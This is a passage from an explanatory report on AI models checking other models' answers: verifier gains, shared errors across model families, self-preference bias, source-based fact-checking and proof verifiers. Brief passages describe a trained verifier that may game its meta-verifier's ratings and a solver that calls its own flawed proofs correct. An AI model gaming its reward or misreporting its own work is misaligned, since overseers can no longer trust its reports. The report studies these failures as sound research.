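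Verifier gain was largest when the checker and solver came from different model families, and smallest when a model checked its own answers. More capable models were no better at improving their own results. Models that were better at solving the problems accepted wrong answers from themselves and their own family more often, but accepted wrong answers from other families slightly less often.

Lu and colleagues compared Qwen models before and after reasoning training, which raised the Qwen3 models' accuracy at solving problems by 35.4%. After the training, the models accepted more of their own wrong answers and gained less from checking themselves, but they became more useful as checkers for models from other families.

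Lu and colleagues measured how similar two models' solutions were in wording and content, and found that a checker accepted more of a solver's wrong answers when their solutions were more alike. A checker tends to accept mistaken reasoning if it would have made the same mistake. When the solver and checker came from different model families, the gain from checking fell significantly as similarity rose. When they came from the same family, the gains were too small to show a clear pattern.

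However, part of the advantage of cross-family checks probably comes from differences in the solvers' accuracy. When a Qwen3 model checks itself, it is checking a strong solver, which has little room to improve. A solver that is 95% accurate can gain at most five points. When it checks other families, it mostly checks weaker solvers, which make more mistakes and more obvious ones. Averaging over all solvers in other families therefore mixes the effect of checking a weaker solver with the effect of checking a different family. Lu and colleagues also treated a base model and its trained version as separate families, so some of the cross-family pairs came from the same company.

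Gains were also larger for logic puzzles, Sudoku and mathematics than for general knowledge, social science or graduate-level science. A completed Sudoku is quick to check even if it took a long search to solve, because the checker only has to look for repeated digits. Checking a matrix product or a recalled fact has no such shortcut. A checker can confirm from memory which treaty ended a war only if it could have answered the question itself. A second model helps with such questions if it knows something the solver doesn't, or if it can open a source.

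### When a more capable checker helps

Zhou and colleagues separately varied the difficulty of the problem, the ability of the solver and the ability of the checker. They had 15 models make 64 attempts at each of about 4,400 problems, and measured difficulty by the average success rate. Each model then judged a sample of the answers from all 15.

Checkers accepted right answers less often on harder problems, but difficulty had no consistent effect on how often they rejected wrong ones. Checkers often solve the problem themselves and compare results. On a hard problem, the checker's own solution is more likely to be wrong, which can lead it to reject a right answer that doesn't match. In the hard group of problems, the checker's own solution contained a mistake in 39.1% of the cases where it rejected a right answer.

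Stronger solvers, by contrast, made mistakes that were harder to catch. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics answers from Llama-3.1-8B, a weak solver, but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak solvers contradict themselves or make other obvious errors. A strong solver tends to make its mistake early, for example by overlooking a case, and then reason correctly from there, so a checker looking for inconsistencies finds none. Zhou and colleagues used another model to label contradictions and other obvious errors, and found that they became rarer as solvers improved.

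Checkers that were better at solving the problems themselves were more accurate overall, but the benefit depended on the difficulty and subject of the problem. On problems of medium difficulty, accuracy rose steadily with the checker's ability. On hard mathematics problems, it levelled off at about 65%, where guessing would give 50%, and on hard problems in the other subjects it hardly changed. On easy problems, the largest improvements came only once a checker could solve about 90% of them itself.

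A bigger checker can be a waste of money. GPT-4o was barely more useful as a checker than the small Qwen2.5-7B on the easiest and hardest problems, and its advantage shrank as the solver got stronger. In those cases, neither checker raised accuracy by more than about ten points. The best results came from pairing a strong checker with a fairly weak solver. On 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma2-9B trailed the larger Gemma2-27B by 10.3 points, but the gap fell to 2.5 points when GPT-4o filtered both models' answers.

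The models in this experiment are now old, and all except GPT-4o were open models with at most 72 billion parameters. A current checker can solve many of the problems in the hard group, so the levelling off would start at harder problems. The mechanism should still apply, because a checker that works by solving the problem again is reliable only on problems it can solve.

### A direct comparison of fresh-context and outside reviewers

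The experiments so far used questions with a single right answer. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) used longer pieces of work and tried to separate the effect of the reviewer's context from that of its identity. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 artifacts: ten pieces of Python code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. In separate sessions, the same model planted five errors in each, 150 in all, including factual errors, contradictions and missing functions. Reviewers then checked the artifacts under ten arrangements, in 900 sessions.

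The table shows five of the arrangements. The reviewers in the last four rows saw only the artifact and were given essentially the same prompt. F1 combines the share of planted errors that a review found with the share of its findings that matched a planted error.

| Reviewer | Planted errors found | Findings that matched | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, same conversation | 28.3% | 26.2% | 27.1% |
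| Claude Opus 4.6, fresh context | 27.1% | 31.5% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23.9% | 34.2% | 27.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.3% | 29.2% | 29.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 39.8% | 27.5% | 32.1% |

A fresh context alone added 1.5 points to F1, which could be due to chance. Both Gemini models scored about the same as Claude reviewing its own work, so changing the company alone also did little. GPT-5.4 found many more errors, which suggests that the reviewer's ability matters more than its independence. But its F1 was not significantly higher than that of the fresh-context review, and Song did not measure the models' ability separately. GPT-5.4 is also a newer generation than the Gemini models. Only a second round of self-review in the same conversation did significantly worse than a fresh-context review.

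The reviewers differed more in which errors they found. On average, two fresh-context Claude reviews shared 52% of the errors that either one found. The overlap was 46% between a Claude review and a GPT-5.4 review that had also seen the original request, and 37% between a Claude review and a Gemini 2.5 Flash review. A self-review and a fresh-context review overlapped by 60%, so starting a new session did little to change which errors Claude found.

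One fresh-context Claude review plus one GPT-5.4 review found 85 of the 150 errors (56.7%), significantly more than the 64 (42.7%) found by two fresh-context Claude reviews. On the 29 artifacts where Song could compare the mixed pair with two GPT-5.4 reviews, the mixed pair found 82 of 145 errors and the two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76. That difference could be due to chance, so the gain over two Claude reviews may come from adding a better reviewer rather than from mixing models. A team can test whether mixing models is worthwhile by comparing the mixed pair with two runs of its best reviewer.

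The best choice also varied with the material. On code, fresh-context Claude had an F1 of 40.7%, while GPT-5.4 had 37.2% when given the original request and 29.8% without it. On the tutorials, every arrangement with an outside model beat every arrangement with Claude. The best F1 scores were 42.1% with an outside model and 24.5% with Claude. Song did not test these differences for significance.

Outside reviewers also introduced false alarms by sometimes reporting a real feature or tool as invented because they did not know it. A keyword search attributed 187 of their 1,995 unmatched findings to gaps or biases in the reviewer's knowledge, and 136 of those 187 were of this type. The risk is greatest when the solver knows about newer software than the checker does.

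The experiment has several weaknesses. Song is its only author, the artifacts were in Korean, and a program decided whether a finding matched a planted error. The program counted a finding as a match if it pointed to the right line, even if it described a different problem, and nobody checked these decisions by hand. The program also compared the words of each finding with Korean descriptions. In the first run, which supplied the headline figures, 20 of the 30 fresh-context Claude reviews were in English, so the program may have missed some of their correct findings. That would exaggerate the advantage of adding GPT-5.4.

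The records of the Claude reviews are weaker than the rest because they contain no raw model output, only results that another Claude session copied into files. Song discarded one run after finding 92% of its descriptions word for word in the script that wrote the files, and calls the remaining records unverified. The headline figures are also near the top of their ranges. With other combinations of runs, the mixed pair found 44.7% to 56.7% of the errors, and two fresh-context reviews found 30.0% to 42.7%.

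### Different models make the same mistakes

In Song's best combination, the Claude review found 56 errors and the GPT-5.4 review found 64. If the two reviews had been independent, together they would have found about 96 different errors. They found 85, because some errors are hard for both models.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models make the same mistakes, using more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. On another set, where most questions had ten options, they did so 42% of the time, compared with about 13% at random.

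Suppose a checker solves each question itself, accepts the solver's answer only if the two match, and is wrong on half of the questions the solver gets wrong. If their answers match 60% of the time when both are wrong, the checker accepts 30% of the solver's wrong answers. If they match only a third of the time, it accepts about 17%. For a solver that is 60% accurate and a checker that accepts 90% of right answers, the accepted answers are 82% accurate at the higher match rate and 89% accurate at the lower one.

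Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company, or with the same underlying design, shared more of their mistakes. More accurate models also shared more of their mistakes, even after accounting for company and design. A more capable checker makes fewer mistakes, but a larger share of its mistakes match a capable solver's. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend with a measure that corrects for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. Harder questions produced only slightly more similar answers, so difficulty does not explain most of the trend.

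A model with a different brand name isn't necessarily a different model. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had disclosed a connection. A harness designer can run the same comparison on a few hundred questions with known answers before choosing a checker.

Shared mistakes also distort scores when one model grades others against its own answers. In Kim and colleagues' tests, each judge overrated models that were less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. It underrated more accurate models, because it marked their right answers as wrong on questions it had got wrong itself. The overrating was often worst for models from the same company as the judge.

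Larger panels have the same limit as the MATH-500 judges, whose extra votes mostly confirmed shared errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that the best single judge beat the whole panel, because weaker judges that tended to err together could outvote it. In an earlier experiment by Verga and colleagues, a panel of several small, varied models outperformed one large judge. The two results are compatible if the panels differed in how much their members' mistakes overlapped.

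Changing the type of judge may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with cheaper and faster "decision models" at grading against written criteria. The language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one decision model, Jev, even when they reasoned at length. This may be because the judges had similar training or because they all read the criteria too literally. The human graders whose marks served as the standard also disagreed with each other on some items, so some of the shared errors may be reasonable readings.

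### Do models favour their own work?

A model that checks its own work may rate it too highly. According to *Breaking the Mirror* (2025), Panickssery and colleagues showed in 2024 that leading models could recognise their own texts and preferred them to others. Models that were better at recognising their own texts had a stronger preference for them, and further training increased both recognition and preference.

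A model that prefers its own answers is biased only if those answers are no better than the alternatives. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that a strong model judging its own answers against a much weaker model's could be right to choose its own every time, and that early measures would have counted this as bias. Later experiments therefore compare the judge's verdicts with known correct answers or with the verdicts of models that wrote none of the answers being judged.

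Some bias remains after such corrections. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) measured it as a ratio in which 1 means a judge treats its own output like any other. One suspected cause is that judges favor predictable text, and their own text is very predictable to them. Among equally predictable texts, the ratio was still 1.48 on coding problems, but only 1.03 on health questions. When a judge correctly identified a coding answer as its own, the ratio was 1.88.

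In a harness, this bias causes extra false acceptances in self-checks and fresh-context checks. A new session hides who wrote the work, but the model may still recognise its own style. An outside checker avoids this bias, though it may still accept a mistake it would have made itself.

### Choosing which checks need a model

Some criteria do not need a model. If a firm must disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days, a short program can check the deadline by comparing two dates, but deciding whether a conflict is "material" takes judgment. Rhodes (2026), in *Not Self-Decidable*, asked whether models can tell which criteria a program can check and which need judgment. If they could, a harness could send each criterion to the right checker without human help. Sending the date comparison to a model wastes model calls. If the question of materiality goes to a program instead,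 the program passes every disclosure that mentions a conflict, and nobody notices that it never assessed whether the conflict was material.

Rhodes had Claude Sonnet, Claude Opus, GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B sort 832 conditions from six sources, including the EU's AI Act, guidance from the US financial regulator FINRA and the rules of a working credit agent. On clear cases, agreement between the models scored 0.92 to 0.99, where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement. On conditions from the regulations, agreement between pairs of models fell to between 0.20 and 0.50.

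No model was consistently the most cautious. GPT-4o assigned only 1% of the regulatory conditions that needed judgment to a program, the lowest share of the four models, but it assigned 71% of the credit agent's rules to one, the highest share. The agent's rules look mechanical because they mention data fields such as "customer_consent_logged". A newer reasoning model that Rhodes added later did worse, with 41% on the regulations and 92% on the agent's rules.

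Asking several models helped only when they made different mistakes. When all four agreed that a program could decide whether a regulatory condition was met, they were right 97% of the time. On the credit agent's rules, where they tended to make the same mistake, they were right 83% of the time, and 67% of those rules were suitable for a program anyway.

Rhodes also tried a practical test. A model wrote a program for each condition, and the harness kept the program if its verdicts matched those of a judge model. On conditions where the judge's verdict varied from case to case, 27 programs matched it perfectly, and 66.7% of them were for conditions that a program could settle. A program could settle 62.2% of all the conditions where the verdict varied, so a perfect match was hardly any evidence that a program could settle the condition. A program can match the judge because both make the same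 mistake.

A stricter test, which used no model's opinion, required a program to read data that the agent could not alter, change its verdict when that data changed, and keep its verdict when the harness reworded the record. This excludes a check on "customer_consent_logged", because the agent fills in that field itself. On the credit agent's rules, the test rejected five of the seven conditions that all four models had wrongly assigned to a program. But programs could then replace only 27% of the judge calls, compared with 56% when the harness relied on unanimous agreement.

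The evidence on agents is thin because it comes from 73 conditions in one agent's rules, only 24 of which needed judgment, and from 36 made-up records. Another weakness is that models supplied the reference labels for the regulations. But agreement between models was again low, at 0.34 to 0.48, on 53 FINRA rules that a person had sorted without seeing the models' answers.

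## Does a checker reduce made-up facts?

The low verifier gains on factual recall suggest that a checker without sources can confirm a fact only if it already knows it. It can still notice when a solver is guessing. For example, DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Kalai's birthday, so at least two had to be wrong. That inconsistency is a reason to withhold the answer, but it does not reveal the correct date. A checker that opens a reliable source can reject a wrong answer and supply the right one. A system can therefore reduce its false statements by correcting them or by withholding answers, and many published results do not separate the two.

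### Chain-of-Verification

*Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method that much claim-by-claim checking builds on. A single model, with no access to sources, drafts an answer, writes questions that test the facts in the draft, answers them and then rewrites the draft. In the paper's example, a model listed Hillary Clinton among politicians born in New York. When asked where she was born, it answered Chicago, and the final list left her out.

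Checking can reduce made-up facts because a model may know a fact and still get it wrong in a longer answer. Llama 65B, the model in the main experiments, got only 17% of the names right when it wrote lists, but it answered about 70% of questions correctly when asked about each name separately.

The gain depends on the model answering the questions without seeing its draft, because a model that can see the draft tends to repeat its mistakes. On biographies, answering each question in a separate session raised the share of facts that an automatic fact-checker supported from 60.8% to 63.7%. Adding a step that compared each answer with the draft raised it to 71.4%. Open questions also worked better than yes-or-no questions, and in some examples ChatGPT agreed with a stated fact whether or not it was true.

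Most of the improvement came from shorter answers. On 56 questions asking for people of a certain profession born in a certain city, the average list went from 0.59 correct names and 2.95 wrong ones to 0.38 correct and 0.68 wrong. The share of correct names rose from 17% to 36%, even though there were fewer of them. In biographies, the average number of facts fell from 16.6 to 12.3, while the share that were supported rose from 55.9% to 71.4%. Supported facts therefore fell slightly, from roughly 9.3 before the check to 8.8 after it, while unsupported facts fell from about 7.3 to 3.5.

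On 418 questions with several short answers each, the method raised the share of the model's answers that were right from 40% to 50%, and the share of expected answers that the model gave from 38% to 46%. Deleting wrong answers would raise only the first figure, so the model must have replaced some of them with right ones it could already produce.

Questioning a model doesn't help with a fact it never learned. On very rare facts, a PerplexityAI product that searched for sources still did better than Chain-of-Verification. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) warns that the method may confirm wrong answers in specialized fields such as engineering.

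### How often models guess

The number of false statements a checker can remove depends on how often the solver guesses. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of 3,000 open questions on subjects including law, health and software. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as wrong answers divided by all responses that are not correct, including partial answers and refusals. This rate measures how often a model answers wrongly when it should have admitted it did not know.

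Leading models differ widely on this measure. At maximum effort, GPT-6.2 Astra had a rate of 59% and GPT-6.2 Sol 55%, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026). The lowest rates were 4%, for Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort. The small model LFM3-1.7B came next at 8%, so a model with little knowledge can still avoid guessing.

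High accuracy does not stop a model from guessing, either. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest accuracy, 79%, and a net score of 67. Since the net score subtracts wrong answers from right ones, the model must have answered about 12% of the questions wrongly, more than half of the 21% it did not get right.

Suppose two solvers each know the answers to 70 of 100 questions. One guesses on 59% of the rest and the other on 4%, so the first gives about 18 wrong answers and the second about 1. A perfect check that could only withhold answers would remove nearly all of that difference, but both solvers would still answer only 70 questions correctly. Getting more than 70 right would require new information. A large fall in hallucinations may therefore mean only that the check made a frequent guesser behave like a model that already declines to answer when it doesn't know.

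### Self-critique compared with a source

In *Design Loops, Not Prompts*, Marin (2026) compared checking from memory with checking against a source. Claude Opus 4.8 answered 120 questions from HaluEval, a hallucination benchmark, under four setups. GPT-5.5 graded the final answers.

| How the model answered | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| From memory, with no check | 40.0% |
| From memory, then reviewed its own answer | 43.3% |
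| From memory, then a program compared the answer with a source | 19.2% |
| With the source from the start | 5.8% |

Self-critique produced four more wrong answers than no check, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Comparing answers with a source roughly halved the errors, which is too large a difference to be due to chance.

The program in the third arrangement checked the answer without asking a model to judge it. It converted the question, the answer and the source into vectors, lists of numbers that are close together when texts have similar meanings. If the answer's vector was too far from the source's, the harness gave the solver the source and asked it to rewrite the answer, up to three times.

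The test was unequal by design, since only one of the two checks had access to the source. The most useful result may be in the last row, where giving the solver the source at the start left 7 wrong answers, compared with 23 when the solver saw it only after a flag. In the latter case, the solver never saw the source for wrong drafts that the program passed. A team that already has the right document should give it to the solver first and use the check to catch the remaining errors.

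HaluEval also supplies a suitable source for each question, so the checker does not have to find one. Marin developed the program. An early run with a different solver did not show the same gain. Marin reports only hallucination rates, so the results do not distinguish corrected answers from any the model declined to give.

### Checking an answer claim by claim

A long answer can be right in nine places and wrong in one, so a single verdict on the whole answer is of little use. Claim-by-claim checking starts by splitting the answer into the smallest statements that a checker can verify separately, such as "Trastuzumab is indicated for HER2-positive breast cancer." Each statement has to make sense alone, so the checker must replace "it" in "It is given for a year" with the name of the drug before looking the statement up.

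The next step is to find evidence for each claim. A separate search for each one can turn up passages that the solver did not see when it wrote the answer. *VeriFact* (2025) checks medical text about a patient against that patient's health record, and its performance depended most on how many facts from the record the checker received. Performance was still rising at 50 facts, the most that the hardware allowed.

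A checker that can search still needs some knowledge of the subject, because without it the checker may search for the wrong thing. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) gives the example of a question about MCP (Model Context Protocol). A model that does not know what the acronym stands for might search for "Multi Client Persistence" and find nothing useful.

The checker then marks the claim as supported, contradicted or unfounded. "Unfounded" means that the search found no evidence either way, which may reflect a gap in the document collection. A system that allows only "true" and "false" has to give a claim one of those labels even when it finds no evidence. *MedFact* (2025), a data set of health answers in Chinese, uses finer labels: supported, partially supported, refuted, uncertain and not applicable.

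If the checker marks a claim as contradicted by a source, the solver can use that source to correct it. If the claim is marked as unfounded, the solver has no source to correct it with, so the system can only delete the claim, label it as unverified or search again. The solver then fits the changes into the full answer, which can introduce new mistakes.

### Results from a medical system

In *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* (2026), Vladika, Domres and colleagues tested these steps on cancer and neurology questions. GPT-4o wrote each answer using passages from medical guidelines. It then split each answer into claims, with a median of seven per answer, searched the guidelines again for each claim and marked it true or false. It rewrote false claims and checked them again, for up to three rounds, before revising the full answer.

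The system also treated the question as a source. Otherwise, it might have marked a patient's age or test result as false because no guideline mentions it.

Medical experts judged the results on 215 questions:

| Questions | False claims caught | Flags that were right | Answers improved | Answers made worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate cancer, used to tune the system (50) | 78% | 66% | 20% | 8% |
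| Prostate and breast cancer (60) | 47% | 100% | 10% | 0% |
| Real patient cases (40) | 46% | 85% | 50% | 7.5% |
| Neurology (65) | 52% | 86% | 7.7% | 3% |

These were mostly corrections. The experts judged that rewriting improved 92% to 100% of the claims the system had rightly flagged as false. The system wrongly flagged no more than 4% of true claims, but in the real patient cases, rewriting made 17% of those wrongly flagged claims false.

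Even with the guidelines, the checker accepted about half of the false claims outside the questions used for tuning. Adding worked examples to the prompts helped the system catch more false claims, but it also wrongly flagged more true ones. With no examples, it caught 44% of false claims, and 95% of its flags were right. With four examples in each prompt, it caught 78%, but only 61% of its flags were right.

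Answers improved most on the real patient cases, probably because these were complex and no guideline passage contained a ready answer. But a single medically trained scientist judged those answers, supervised by the doctor who wrote the prompts. In the second set, 10% of answers improved. Four doctors judged that set independently, and a fifth settled ties.

The abstract reports improvement in up to 50% of answers and detection of up to 80% of hallucinations. The first figure comes from GPT-4o on the real patient cases, but the second comes from MedGemma 27B, an open medical model, on the tuning questions. GPT-4o caught between 25% and 50% of hallucinations on the three sets that had any. Only about 1% or 2% of claims in those sets were hallucinations, so each percentage is based on a handful of cases. The other false claims were less serious inaccuracies.

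Vladika and colleagues also compared their fact-checking system with self-refine, in which a model gives itself general feedback and rewrites its answer. On AMEGA, a benchmark that scores how well answers follow medical guidelines, fact-checking raised GPT-4o's score from 25.4 to 26.5, while self-refine raised it to 28.3. The two methods did about equally well with recent Gemini models. Fact-checking worked better for Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, raising its score from 20.2 to 24.6, while self-refine raised it to 21.0.

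AMEGA is a poor test of hallucination alone because it also rewards completeness. General feedback may prompt a capable model to add advice that its first draft left out, which can raise its score. Claim-by-claim checking covers only the claims already in the answer, so it cannot catch omissions. A team that wants both complete and accurate answers would need a separate check for completeness.

### When one company's model reviews another's report

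Microsoft sells second-model review in Researcher, a Copilot agent that searches for information and writes reports. According to Microsoft, when the Critique feature is used, GPT writes the report and Claude reviews it. Claude looks for unreliable sources, missing material and important uncited claims, then produces an improved report.

*Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (gauravanand, 2026), a post on Microsoft's blog, describes the company's own test of Critique on DRACO, a set of 100 complex research tasks from the AI search company Perplexity and academic researchers. GPT-5.2 scored each report against written criteria for its task. Critique scored 2.58 points higher than single-model Researcher on factual accuracy, 3.33 points higher on breadth and depth of analysis, and 3.04 points higher on presentation.

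The accuracy score is the most relevant result, but it does not measure how many statements are false. A report might score higher because the reviewer removed an error or because it added a correct fact missing from the draft. Breadth and presentation improved more than accuracy, which suggests that Critique works partly as a general editor. Microsoft interprets the accuracy gain as evidence that the reviewer challenges weak claims.

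The test also doesn't show that the second company's model in particular made the difference, because it had no version in which GPT reviewed its own draft in a fresh session. A second pass by the same model might have done as well. Microsoft's headline figure, a 13.88% higher overall score, is even weaker evidence about the effect of the review, because it compares Critique with Perplexity's research agent, a different product.

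### Invented packages and functions

Coding models sometimes import a software package that does not exist or call a function that its package does not contain. A short program is a better tool than a second model for catching these errors. Each major programming language has public registries of available packages, so the program can look up the package name there. It can then load the package to check whether it contains the function. This also prevents false alarms about features too new for a checking model to recognize.

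The lookup has to use the same version of the package as the project. Developers add, rename and remove functions between versions, so documentation for the latest release can mislead a checker when the project uses an older one.

Finding the name shows only that the package or function exists. The package may be unrelated to the task, and an attacker can publish harmful code under a package name that models tend to invent. A real function may also do something other than what the solver expects, which the checker can detect only by reading the documentation or running the code.

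A failed lookup also identifies an error without fixing it. Deleting the line that imports an invented package leaves the program broken, so the solver must find a real package or write the missing code itself. References in a report raise the same two issues. A catalogue can show that a cited article exists, but someone must still read it to check whether it supports the claim.

### The case against using AI to check AI

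Woollacott (2026), in *Business leaders are using AI to cross-check AI outputs*, calls the practice "an accident waiting to happen". The article reports a survey by the research company GWI, in which 56% of UK business leaders said they had made a major decision based on AI output that later proved wrong or misleading. The survey shows that AI mistakes reach important decisions, but it did not measure whether checking with a second AI changes how many do.

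A check can raise users' confidence more than it raises accuracy. Vladika and colleagues cite a randomized trial in which doctors trusted AI recommendations more when the system split each recommendation into claims linked to guidelines. Yet in their own tests, about half of the false claims passed the check. A doctor who assumes that checked claims are true may be less careful with those false claims than with an unchecked answer.

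Sources do not fully solve the problem, because they can be wrong. Marin's program measures whether an answer agrees with its source, and it did no better than chance on a truthfulness benchmark. An answer that repeats an outdated guideline from its source would pass the program's check.

However, these objections apply most strongly to a checker that relies on memory. Kamoi and colleagues found that correction works when reliable outside feedback is available. A checker that retrieves evidence can also show it to readers, who then don't have to trust the checker as much, provided the link leads to the right passage. In Vladika and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o's first choice of supporting passage was correct 75% of the time, and its top three choices included the correct passage 92% of the time.

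In *Fact-Checking Large Language Model Responses to a Health Care Prompt*, an imagined patient asks a model to judge a health statement and name the website domain of each source. The patient could check the claim faster if the model also quoted the relevant passage, because a domain alone leaves them to search the whole site for the evidence.

Disagreement between models can also show a reader which claims to check. Microsoft's Council feature has an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model write separate reports, and a third model summarizes where the reports agree and differ. The points of agreement still need sources, since different models often make the same mistake.

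## Does a checker help in mathematics and other reasoning?

A checker often needs an outside source to catch a false fact. It needs less outside help to check a proof, because each step should follow from earlier steps or known results. But it has to read the whole argument, since faulty reasoning can still reach a true conclusion.

### Finding the first faulty step

Here is a short proof that x² − x is greater than 2 whenever x is greater than 2:

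1. Since x is greater than 2, x² is greater than 4.
2. By assumption, x is greater than 2.
3. Subtracting the second inequality from the first gives x² − x > 4 − 2 = 2.

The conclusion is true, but step 3 is invalid because subtracting one inequality from another can give a false result. For example, 5 > 4 and 3 > 0, but 5 − 3 is not greater than 4 − 0. A checker should quote step 3, explain the error and return the proof. The solver can then repair it by writing x² − x as x(x − 1). The first factor is greater than 2 and the second is greater than 1, so the product is greater than 2.

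Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, tell their verifier to label each fault as a critical error or a justification gap, without fixing it. The subtraction above is a critical error, and their instructions use the same mistake as an example. After finding a critical error, the verifier skips every step that depends on it but still checks independent parts, such as other cases. When a step may be true but lacks a proper argument, the verifier notes a justification gap, assumes the step is true and continues. A very strict verifier might report a gap in step 1, because the proof does not explain why squaring preserves the inequality.

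### One model as author and referee

In Huang and Yang's system, the same model acts as both solver and verifier. The solver writes a proof and improves it once, and the verifier lists its faults. An optional step removes from the list any faults that turn out not to be real. The solver then revises the proof, and the cycle repeats. The system accepts a proof only if it passes the verifier five times.

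Requiring a proof to pass five checks reduces false acceptances but increases false alarms. The checker in the earlier example accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. If its verdicts were independent, only 0.2% of wrong proofs and 59% of right ones would pass all five checks. Real verdicts are correlated, as with the MATH-500 judges, so repetition helps less than this.

Huang and Yang tested the system on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a six-problem contest for school students. It solved five of the six problems with each of three models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5. They compared this with results from MathArena, a project that tests models on mathematics contests. MathArena had each model write 32 solutions to a problem and choose the best one for human grading. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 31.6%, Grok-4 21.4% and GPT-5 38.1%.

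Checking is only one possible reason for the large difference. Gemini used almost all of its 32,768 reasoning tokens on the first draft, and each later step gave it a new allowance. Huang and Yang also ran the whole procedure several times. They did not measure the verifier's error rates, but they thought it seldom missed critical errors and sometimes reported trivial gaps.

MathArena later ran the published code on a contest for university students held after its release. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 94.5% with the system and 57.7% without it. This is good independent evidence for the system as a whole, though the model again used more computation with the system than without it.

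All three models failed on the sixth Olympiad problem. Gemini's attempt rested on a false assumption about where tiles could lie on a grid. Finding such a mistake does not give the solver the new idea it needs.

According to *Agent Solves Stubborn Math Problems*, Google DeepMind's Aletheia also uses one model for its generator, verifier and reviser. That model, Gemini 3 Deep Think, explores several lines of reasoning in parallel. In *Accelerating Mathematical and Scientific Discovery with Gemini Deep Think*, Luong and Mirrokni (2026) explain that Aletheia returns a solution if the verifier finds it correct, sends it to the reviser if it needs minor fixes, and has the generator start again if it is critically flawed. Aletheia can also report that it failed, which made it more efficient for researchers to use.

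Luong and Mirrokni compared Aletheia with Deep Think working alone on increasing amounts of computation. Aletheia scored about 46% on doctoral-level exercises, while Deep Think scored at most about 38%. On Olympiad-level problems, Aletheia scored slightly above Deep Think's best result of about 90% and used less computation, so extra computation probably doesn't explain the gain. But Aletheia could also search the web, so checking may not account for all of the gain.

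Open research problems are a harder test. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports running Aletheia on 700 conjectures listed as open in a database of Paul Erdős's problems. The model's own checks left 212 candidate solutions for human experts to judge, and the paper counts 13 problems as addressed. Luong and Mirrokni credit Aletheia with solving four open questions autonomously. The drop from 212 to 13 shows how much work the model's checks left for the experts, but it is not a false-acceptance rate, because a proof can be valid and still answer a misreading of the question.

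### Checking the checker's findings

A proof checker can also invent faults, and *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) shows how training can encourage this. Experts scored proofs 1 if they were complete and rigorous, 0.5 if they had minor errors or omissions, and 0 if they were fatally flawed. The researchers then trained a verifier to predict these scores, rewarding it more the closer its prediction came.

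This reward does not depend on the verifier's reasons. Suppose a proof deserves a score of 0 because it omits a case. A verifier that gives it 0 but marks a correct step as wrong still receives the full reward. A solver that follows this review will rewrite the correct step and still omit the case.

Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second checker, called a meta-verifier. It reads the problem, the proof and the review, and judges whether the reported faults exist and justify the score. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating, so that invented faults lowered the reward even when the score was right. The average rating of the reviews rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the predicted scores stayed as accurate as before. However, the meta-verifier itself gave these ratings, so part of the rise may come from the verifier learning to get high ratings without reporting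 faults more accurately.

Checking a reported fault is easier than finding one, and Shao and colleagues used this to produce new training data. The verifier reviewed each new proof many times, and meta-verification checked any faults it reported. If meta-verification confirmed enough of the reviews that gave the lowest score, the proof received that score. If it confirmed none of the reported faults, the proof received a 1. The system discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced human scoring entirely.

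The researchers also wanted the solver to judge its own work honestly. When they asked it to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the separate verifier easily found flaws. They therefore based 24% of the solver's reward on the accuracy of its self-assessment, so that it received a higher reward for admitting an error than for denying it.

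The finished model both writes and checks proofs. For the hardest problems, it writes 64 proofs and reviews each one 64 times. It then revises the highest-scoring proofs, using mainly the reviews that found faults. It repeats this for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if a proof passes all 64 checks. By expert grading, the model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 IMO. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate contest in which the best human score was 90.

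These contest results include no comparison run that used the same computation without checking. In a smaller experiment, the model assessed and revised its proofs of 31 problems shortlisted for the 2024 IMO. The proofs improved as the maximum number of attempts rose from one to eight, but the researchers' own verifier graded them. On contest problems that the model did not fully solve, it usually identified real faults in its proofs, so a user would know where the argument fails.

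### Searching for errors, then confirming them

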